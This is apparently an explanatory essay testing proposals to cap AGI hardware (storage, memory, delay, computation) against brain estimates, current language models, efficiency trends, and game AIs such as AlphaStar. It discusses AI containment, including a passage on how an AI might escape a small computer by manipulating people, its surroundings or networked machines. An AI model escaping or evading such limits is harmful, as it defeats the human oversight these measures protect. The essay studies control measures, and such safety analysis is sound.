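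Suppose a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit. A choice among eight equally likely options has an entropy of 3 bits, so the machine would wait 0.65 seconds. If one of the eight were right 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy would fall to about 0.56 bits and the delay to 0.28 seconds. A choice among a million equally likely options would take only 3.2 seconds, because each doubling of the number of options adds 0.15 seconds.

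Hick's subjects pressed a key to match a lamp, with at most ten lamps to choose from. People choosing among a million serious options, such as possible designs for a bridge, take months. A machine that obeyed Hick's law would therefore respond to flashing lights at a human pace but make difficult decisions far faster than any person. The 2020 paper still describes the law but no longer recommends building it into the machine.

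Another way to slow a computer is to lower its clock speed, the rate at which the processor steps through its work. Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls at about 5 to 80 cycles a second, and individual neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reject a clock of about 10 cycles a second because an ordinary processor would then probably be too slow to show human-level intelligence in real time. A brain does an enormous number of things at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few in each cycle. To do 10¹⁵ operations a second at 10 cycles a second, a machine would have to do 10¹⁴ in every cycle. They suggest either measuring how often the brain's processes refresh or building a computer that works more like a brain, but neither suggestion yet gives a figure for the clock speed.

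In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister later estimated that people act on about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about 1 bit because English text is so predictable. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities, although the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

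A person who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day over eighty years would take in about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 2 GB, which is within Byrnes's estimate. The rate leaves out much of what the nervous system does automatically, such as keeping the body upright, so it suits a machine that communicates in text better than a robot. A chatbot limited to 10 bits a second would write no faster than that typist, and a supervisor could read everything as it appeared. The limit would not affect how much the chatbot computed between words.

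### Computation

Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also cap the machine at the number of operations a human brain performs each second. They cite two estimates of this number, one by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Bostrom.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion in images, then scaling up to the whole brain. The 2018 paper gives his result as 100 MIPS, or 100 million instructions a second. The 2020 paper gives it as 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, without mentioning the change. The later figure must be right, because Moravec put the retina alone at 10⁹ calculations a second, which is ten times 100 MIPS.

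In 1998, Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result down from 2.5 × 10¹⁷.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more detailed study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a computer does each second. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes four methods:

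- The mechanistic method counts the signals in the brain and estimates what it would take to model each one. Carlsmith multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second and then by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already imitate and scales up. Moravec's retina figure leads to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals lead to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
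- The limit method uses physics. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of the standard kind.
- The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information around. One rough comparison suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, while another suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

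Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise ten images a second, and at that rate the network would use 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that fully matching human vision would take a hundred times more computation and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls the percentages "very made-up".

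Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Much of the difference from Bostrom's figure comes from their estimates of how often neurons fire. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse, while Carlsmith thinks 0.1 to 1 is more plausible.

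Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's estimates are too high, and considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what AGI needs. One of his reasons is that imitating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce the console exactly in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster, but programs that only ran the games well enough had worked on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. A commenter on Byrnes's post disagreed with his estimate, and thought that running a brain model on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because the brain's connections are sparse and GPUs reach their advertised speeds only on dense grids of numbers.

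A safety limit should be low enough that a machine within it can't outperform a person, and none of these figures shows how low that is. Carlsmith estimates how much computation is enough to match a person, which could easily be too high for such a limit. He compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but someone might manage with far fewer.

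Trazzi and Yampolskiy do not expect their machine to come near 10¹⁷ operations a second, because they have already restricted its storage and memory access. But small storage does not guarantee this, since a fast processor can run a 1 MB program repeatedly, billions of times a second if the program is short enough. Slow memory access would limit the processor only if the designers knew how slow to make it, and the authors give no figure. They also mention restricting electricity without saying how much the machine should get.

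### A present-day model against the limits

Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral AI, shows how these limits apply to an actual system. It is open-weight, so people can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. The company released the parameters on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of which are active at a time. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gave 49 billion active parameters when the preview opened on 6 October, but the difference is too small to matter here.

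The model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses four of them plus one that is always on, so only some of its parameters are active. Each of the 52 billion active parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 2 × 52 billion, or 10¹¹, FLOP. Tokens in a very long text require more.

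The computation needed per second depends on how fast the model generates text. Artificial Analysis, which measures the performance of AI models, found that the previous version, Mistral Large 3, produced between 69 and 138 tokens a second, depending on the company hosting it. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 would use about 10¹³ FLOP/s. At 8 bits per parameter, its parameters take up 1.05 TB.

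| Resource | Human estimate | Proposed limit | Mistral Large 4, writing one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10¹¹ to 10¹² bits learned, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits by counting synapses | 10⁷ bits suggested, above 10 GB unsafe | 8.4 × 10¹² bits (1.05 TB) |
| Working memory | 4 to 7 chunks | 2 or 3 pointers | up to 1 million tokens |
| Memory access | unknown | slower than a human | about 5,200 GB a second |
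| Delay | up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | a similar delay | over 1 second before the first token (measured on Mistral Large 3) |
| Output | about 10 bits a second | none | about 400 bits a second |
| Computation | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | no more than a human | about 10¹³ FLOP/s |

The model takes up more than a hundred times the 10 GB storage limit and 840,000 times the suggested 10⁷ bits, but less than a tenth of the lowest synapse-based estimate of a brain's storage. Journal du Net reported plans for a version with 4 bits per parameter, which would take up half the space, still about fifty times the 10 GB limit. To fit within 10 GB, a model could have at most 10 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 20 billion at 4.

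The model's closest equivalent to working memory is its context window, which holds up to a million tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to store. A full window is then 1.7 × 10⁷ bits, more than "Artificial Stupidity" would allow for the machine's entire long-term memory. A person can also consult a million tokens in a long book, but can see only a page or two at a time.

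A fixed delay would do little to slow the model to human speed. Mistral Large 3 took between 1.1 and 1.7 seconds to produce its first token, much longer than the 100 milliseconds proposed for images. But Artificial Analysis's speed tests use prompts of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, which a person reading 300 words a minute would need 25 minutes to read. A model that then produces 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute, nearly forty times as fast as Zheng and Meister's typist.

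Hick's law would slow it much more if every token counted as a decision. A typical token is about four characters long and so carries about 4 bits. With the values used earlier, the delay would be 0.8 seconds per token, or about 56 words a minute, which is an ordinary typing speed.

Computation is the only resource for which the model's use looks modest. It uses about a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate and a ten-thousandth of Bostrom's, though this still reaches the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The 2018 paper mistakenly gives a limit of 100 MIPS, which the model would exceed by a factor of 100,000.

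A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gives similar results to Mistral's. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, it has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and produces 78 tokens a second. It therefore uses about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s and, at 8 bits per parameter, takes up 1.6 TB.

The figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s covers a single stream of text, and the hardware can do far more. The examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight GPUs. According to Byrnes, GPUs from around 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory. At those speeds, one chip would need 52 milliseconds to read the active parameters for one token and about a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Operators avoid leaving the chip's arithmetic units idle by running many streams together, so that the chip can use each parameter for several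 streams after reading it once.

Eight chips of that speed could do up to 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough arithmetic for nearly 800 streams, and the chips Mistral recommends are newer. Such a server exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, though each stream uses only a hundredth of that estimate. A limit on each stream would therefore allow hundreds of copies to run at once. A limit of 10¹⁵ on the whole machine would rule out the server even if it ran only one copy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy write about limiting the AI's hardware, which suggests that they mean the total.

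## Why limited hardware does not guarantee limited intelligence

A limit on a server's total computation still leaves open how well the machine uses it. This is why Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want limits on software. Their argument has three steps:

1. A machine's performance depends on how much it computes and on how good its algorithms are.
2. Nothing guarantees that evolution made the brain do its tasks with the fewest possible operations.
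3. A machine with better algorithms could therefore do fewer operations than a brain and still think better.

This means only that such a machine is possible. But a safety limit is supposed to rule it out, so a hardware limit is not enough by itself.

### A limit that has to shrink

Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a program gets from a given amount of computation. A simple model of step 1 is:

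performance = f(C × E)

Suppose an AI's performance is f(C × E), where C is the number of operations per second, E is algorithmic efficiency, and f is an increasing function. Doubling the efficiency then has the same effect as doubling the hardware speed. If performance reaches human level when C × E equals K, the designer has to keep C at or below K/E to stop the AI from exceeding that level. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a limit that starts at C₀ has to fall to C₀/gᵗ after t years.

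Suppose that today's best software would need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, to match a person. The limit would then have to fall as follows:

| Years from now | Limit if efficiency triples every year (FLOP/s) | Limit if it grows sixfold every year (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 4.6 × 10¹² |
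| 4 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 7.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

If the limit stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, software written five years from now would do as much with it as today's software does with 2.4 × 10¹⁷ or 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That does not mean the machine would be hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent, because nobody knows the shape of f. On some tasks f goes flat, as in noughts and crosses, where no amount of computation improves on perfect play.

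A hardware limit weakens only if the machine's software improves, either because someone updates it or because the machine rewrites its own code. But a law that capped hardware, or a standard design that many developers used, would have to account for future software.

### Whether the brain's algorithms are the best possible

Step 2 is clearly right about tasks that evolution never selected for. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in the minute a person might take to multiply two four-digit numbers, though many of them go to seeing, breathing and so on. A processor needs one multiplication. Similarly, Byrnes, discussing a comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, notes that a superhuman chess program can use a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses.

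These are narrow tasks, and a machine that beats the brain at them might still need more operations for general thinking. Byrnes rates the brain's overall design highly. He guesses that dropping work irrelevant to an AGI, such as processing smells, would save about a factor of two. He expects much larger savings from rewriting the brain's algorithms to suit a chip. For instance, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains half of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem chips don't have. He also points out that people have evolved very little since inventing science, so evolution has had little chance to adapt the brain to it.

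Even someone who thinks the brain is well designed can accept step 3. A limit equal to the brain's operations is too high if the brain uses many of them for work it needs to do only because it is made of cells.

### What a resource limit selects

Marcus Hutter's theory of universal intelligence, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy set aside, gives the clearest picture of what a resource limit does by itself. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be generating what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never ends. Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, in which l is the maximum length of a program in bits and t is the maximum number of steps it may take for each decision. AIXItl works like this:

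1. It searches through proofs, up to some fixed length, for programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn.
2. For each decision, it runs all of these programs for at most t steps. Each one proposes an action and gives an estimate of the reward.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that, by this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that stays within the same limits and has such a proof. The procedure doesn't favour programs that resemble a person, so AIXItl would behave like a human only if human-like behaviour earned the most reward possible within those limits.

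Nobody could build AIXItl either, because its search takes about t × 2ˡ steps for every decision. The limits l and t apply only to each candidate program, not to the search. With the 10⁷ bits of storage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest, the number of possible programs has about three million digits. Ordinary training of a neural network is a crude but practical search of the same kind. A developer fixes the network's size, and training adjusts its parameters to score as well as possible at that size. Developers who want the network to have human weaknesses have to specify them separately.

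The theory does not show that the best program within a given limit outperforms a person. If the limit l is small enough, even the best program will perform poorly. Research on efficiency gives some evidence of how small l would have to be.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

Most published rates are for training, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy's limits apply to the resulting machine. A developer may train a model on thousands of chips and then run it on eight.

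Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They modelled ability as

ability = k ln F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much ability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since the models in each generation share a recipe. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

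The estimate of 6 has a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models. The newest LLaMA generation implies a rate of 20, while the other two generations imply rates of 4 and 5.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published figures and finds uncertainty ranges from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how little computation later developers need to match a level of ability that others have already reached. For each level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with record low computation. The median slope is 16 times a year and a weighted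 average is 60. The author expects about 20 over the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that changes to the core learning algorithms of large language models have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the introduction of the transformer, the network design that nearly all of these models use. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that this saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware and 8 from data.

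For a safety limit, it hardly matters whether a machine thinks better because it learned from better text or because it has a better-designed network. It exceeds the intended level of intelligence just as much either way.

Some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small transformers and measured how much more computation the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others add less than another factor of 10. They traced most of the remaining gain to innovations whose benefits grow with model size. Compared with LSTMs, an older design, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient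 at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

Efficiency therefore depends on the amount of computation, so multiplying C by a fixed E is too simple. At small scale, efficiency rose less than 100 times over eleven years, which is less than about 1.5 times a year, compared with about 2.5 in the original estimate. If a government limited training as well as running, it might be able to lower the hardware ceiling much more slowly than the headline rates suggest. But the evidence is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's reviewer notes that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude.

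Developers also differ at any one time in how much training computation they need to reach a given ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61 times, partly because of techniques that companies keep secret. A regulator who based a limit on published models could therefore set it too high for a company with better techniques of this kind.

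### How fast running becomes more efficient

Model size gives a rough way to estimate how much a saving in training computation would reduce the computation needed to run a model. The best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of the computation used to train it, and the computation needed to produce each token grows with size. A sixfold saving in training would therefore mean about a 2.4-fold saving in running.

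Prices give a more direct estimate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks by the lowest price per token available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To separate the effect of better software from that of competition and cheaper chips, they looked only at open-weight models, which hosts have little room to mark up because any company can offer them, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left an estimated fall of about a factor of 3 a year from better software.

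The threefold column in the table above is therefore closer to the evidence on running a model. That evidence is still based on prices rather than counted operations, and it covers less than two years. The rate also varied with the models' ability. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

Byrnes accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger and better one. Small models therefore improve as the largest ones do. Limiting only the AGI would not stop this, because its developers could still train it on the answers of an unrestricted system. They would have no larger model to use if every AI system were limited.

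The price study also has evidence for hardware limits. The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A cap on spending would have slowed progress considerably without stopping it. A cap on operations per second is weaker, because a machine with no time limit can reason for an hour instead of a minute.

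### What fits in a small machine

The same problem affects limits on storage. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a measure of ability per parameter called density, which is the size a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the given model's actual size. A model with a density of 2 performs as well as a reference model twice its size. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the "densing law" came from a fit to 29 open models, which showed density doubling about every 3.3 months.

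That is a factor of about 12 a year. In a year, a model with 20 billion parameters, which fits into 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter, would match one that now needs about 250 billion. But the trend cannot last. Over five years the factor would be about 300,000, and a network of 67,000 parameters, fewer than the number of vocabulary entries in many language models, would have to match one that now needs 20 billion.

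Facts already seem to resist this compression. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests how many facts 100 open-weight models released since September 2023 know. If the densing law applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about a tenth of that, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models did get better at reasoning for their size, so the gains came from better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures.

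Restricting storage puts a fairly stable limit on what a machine knows, but a poor one on how well it reasons. This partly supports Trazzi and Yampolskiy's wish to keep an encyclopaedia out of the machine, though leaving it out doesn't help if the machine can look things up.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has 21 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 10.5 GB, roughly the amount of storage the paper calls unsafe. Epoch AI notes that the model does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, although the two took about the same computation to train. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion. It therefore needs about fifty times less computation per token than GPT-3 did five years earlier, though its longer reasoning offsets some of that saving.

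OpenAI reported a score of 71.5% on GPQA Diamond for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, compared with about 65% for human specialists. Running the model at 100 tokens a second takes about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain.

A good score on a multiple-choice exam is far from general intelligence, but it exceeds a limit that is supposed to apply to every task, and the model achieves it without using all the computation available.

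### The case that the brain is hard to beat

Jacob Cannell disputes the idea that machines can easily outperform the brain with fewer resources. He argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, in its basic operations and in how it moves signals. In his view, AGI will have to become more like the brain as chips reach the same limits.

If Cannell is right, limiting an AGI's electricity would be better than limiting its operations. A machine that ran on the brain's 20 watts could not do much more raw computation than a brain, however good its chips became. On present hardware it would do far less, because a single GPU, by his estimate, uses about 30 times as much power as a brain.

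However, the argument is about energy per operation, while step 2 is about the number of operations per task. A brain could use nearly the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than a task requires. Byrnes also doubts that the brain is so close to the limit. Some nerve fibres use energy along their whole length to carry a signal, which in principle requires no computation.

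Byrnes and Cannell compare the brain's algorithms with GPT-3's and reach different conclusions. Byrnes assumes that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that part would use 3 × 10¹² operations per thought. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as many. Cannell instead estimates that the brain's language areas learn with about 10²² operations, a thirtieth of what GPT-3's training required, and with far less text. Both calculations are rough, and both could be right. The brain may be less efficient than GPT-3 at thinking but more efficient at learning. In that case, a machine that had to learn everything within human limits would be at a disadvantage, but one that arrived fully trained would not.

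Cannell also objects that memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic speed. He says that a GPU does about as many operations per second as a brain but has roughly a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data. A brain-sized network would therefore need about a thousand GPUs, which could run about a thousand copies of the same mind at human speed but not one copy a thousand times faster.

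Byrnes replies that one chip could handle the small amount of knowledge he thinks a person has. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can fetch about 1,000 GB a second. If the data fitted on the card, it could read through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times a second, or his later figure of 100 GB ten times a second. He doubts that a mind needs to read all its knowledge for every thought. People often fail to recall something until a friend reminds them, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

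If Cannell is right about memory, a designer should limit memory bandwidth as well as operations. That limit would also have to shrink as software improved. For example, models such as gpt-oss-20b already fetch only about a sixth of their parameters for each token.

In an online debate about Cannell's argument, one participant saw a benefit for safety, because if thinking far beyond human level takes a great deal of energy, an electricity company could notice a system that was trying it. Another doubted that this would help much, since people would have lost control long before the AI was using as much energy as a billion brains.

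### Whether there is a safe line for hardware

However good software becomes, some computers must be too small to run a dangerous mind. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks where that line lies. Its author points out that nuclear engineers have a whole field devoted to how much uranium can safely sit in one place, and that computing has nothing comparable. The post gives these judgements:

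| Computer | Memory | Speed (FLOP/s) | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 KB | 2.5 × 10⁴ | almost certainly safe by itself |
| Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer | 8 MB | 1.6 × 10⁸ | probably safe from accidental AGI |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's computer | 4 GB | 1.35 × 10¹⁰ | unknown |
| IBM's Watson in 2011 | 16 TB | 8 × 10¹³ | probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest supercomputers | 1,000 TB | 6 × 10¹⁶ | almost certainly dangerous |

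The argument that an AI could not escape from a Commodore 64 comes closest to a proof. An AI could escape by manipulating people, its physical surroundings or other computers. It would probably need fluent language to manipulate people, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit into 64 KB without compression, let alone their meanings. It would need to simulate its surroundings to manipulate them, but storing the start and end states of a simulation with a grid of just 10 by 10 by 10 points would take 72,000 bytes, which is also too much. It could not attack other computers without a network connection.

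Arguments of this kind show that something necessary will not fit, so they hold for any software. They are much harder to make for machines with more memory. The author thinks someone could probably extend the language argument to 512 KB, but for the Cray-1 relies on the fact that programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing an AGI. That history shows only what people have managed to write so far, so it cannot refute Yudkowsky's claim about what a superintelligence could fit onto a 286 chip.

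The computer that is almost certainly dangerous is 2.4 trillion times faster than the one that is almost certainly safe. One proposal for narrowing this gap is to find the smallest computer that can play chess or Go at expert level, or one that can design a self-copying machine in an unfamiliar simulated world. Such experiments are much safer than building an AGI to see what happens, but they too would measure only the best software that people had found.

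Trazzi and Yampolskiy's numbers fall at very different points on this scale. Their suggested storage of 10⁷ bits, or 1.25 MB, is between the Commodore 64 and the Cray-1, while their upper figure of 10 GB is above the Raspberry Pi. Their computation limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than ten times the speed of Watson, which the author considers probably dangerous. A single RTX 4090 is almost as fast as Watson but has far less memory.

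The author would also set any legal limit about a thousand times below the level that seems safe, because people can link many small computers into a large one. With that margin, and if efficiency triples every year for five years, a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would fall to about 4 × 10⁹, less than a third of the speed of a Raspberry Pi. At that speed, gpt-oss-20b would produce about one token every two seconds.

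## Programs held to human level in games and conversation

Developers have long weakened programs that outperform people, usually to make them more enjoyable opponents or more convincing company. They have pursued three different aims:

- Human results: the program wins and loses as often as a person of some chosen level.
- Human limits: the program works with roughly a person's speed, senses or memory, and wins as often as it can.
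- Human mistakes: the program goes wrong in the same situations as a person, and in the same ways.

A program can have human results, human limits or human mistakes without having the other two. For example, a chess engine that plays perfectly but resigns every second game gets human results without human limits or mistakes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy define artificial stupidity in terms of human results, recommend human limits on hardware, and would build in human mistakes in the form of biases.

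### Opponents designed to lose

In 2003 Lars Lidén wrote "Artificial Stupidity: The Art of Intentional Mistakes", a chapter for video game programmers. As Trazzi and Yampolskiy summarise it, a computer-controlled enemy should move before firing, for instance by rolling as the player enters the room, so that the player has time to notice the fight. Its first shot should miss, which shows where the attack is coming from without hurting the player. Enemies should have horrible aim, so that players think they are dodging bullets. When dozens of enemies surround the player, only two should attack at a time, as in a kung-fu film. Designers also stop enemies from knowing where every weapon in the game is.

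Most of these rules leave the program's ability intact, as do the deliberate errors in Turing's imitation game. An enemy that misses on purpose still has the player's exact position, and a programmer could restore its perfect aim by deleting a few lines of code. Hiding the weapons, however, deprives the program of information, so this rule is a small case of stunting.

Mick West, a co-founder of the game studio Neversoft, argues in Game Developer's *Intelligent Mistakes* that the computer has to lose on purpose by making mistakes that look natural. Slashdot's *Believable Stupidity In Game AI* quotes his objection to the simplest method, which is to let the program compute less. He says a chess program with less computation makes mistakes so stupid that no human would make them.

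### AlphaStar and the limit on speed

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute, a speed usually measured in actions per minute (APM). In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results the following month.

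DeepMind limited AlphaStar's action rate based on human statistics. The program could average at most 600 actions per minute (APM) over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019), the program reacted after 350 milliseconds on average and averaged 277 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or reactions.

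Many viewers disagreed. A cap of 600 APM over 5 seconds allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could take them all in the first second. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its five-second peak was 495 to his 615. But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar peaked in battle, when nearly every action was precise and useful.

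Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar with professionals playing each other. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it, and he could not confidently say that any of them exceeded 450 in combat without padding. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and over 500 on six of them. It had apparently saved its actions for the moments when speed decided the game. DeepMind later noted that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his APM.

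Korzekwa thinks this advantage substantially influenced the games against MaNa, though he considers the question harder to settle than many critics do. In a comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player called the debate misguided, because being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast. If so, slowing a program down directly reduces its skill, but only at tasks done under time pressure. A half-second delay could lose a StarCraft battle, but it would hardly affect a machine with a month to plan a fraud.

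AlphaStar also saw the whole map at once in the ten games it won, while a person has to move a camera around. MaNa beat a later prototype that had to use the camera. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as its predecessors, so the result is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

For the version that Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in October 2019, DeepMind tightened the limits:

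| | Games announced in January 2019 | Version in *Nature* |
|---|---|---|
| View | whole map | one screen at a time, through a camera |
| Actions in any 5 seconds | at most 50 | at most 22, not counting duplicates |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | about 110 ms to process and act, plus a wait between observations of 370 ms on average |
| Result | 10–0 against two professionals | better than 99.8% of ranked players |

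The new action limit was still not strictly human. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains that each of the 22 actions allowed in five seconds can include choosing a unit, an ability and a target, which the game may count as three actions. In principle, AlphaStar could register 66 actions in five seconds, or 792 APM. Vinyals and colleagues report that its peaks in practice were substantially lower than people's. They developed the limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher, and say there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for such matches. TLO, who advised on the limits, thought the new version's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve.

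The *Nature* version is the better test of a speed limit, and it shows that such a limit does not determine how well a program plays. DeepMind also entered an early version, trained only to imitate recorded human games, which ranked above 84% of players. After 44 days of further training against other versions of itself, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8%. The gain came from better play, which a speed limit does not prevent, and not from greater speed or a wider view of the map.

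In smaller training runs, Vinyals and colleagues found that tightening the limit on how often the program could act significantly reduced its performance. To their surprise, loosening the limit also reduced performance, possibly because the program then spent its training perfecting its control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. If that explanation is right, a speed limit during training can help a system learn better strategies, and a designer who wanted a less capable machine might get one that is slower but better at strategy.

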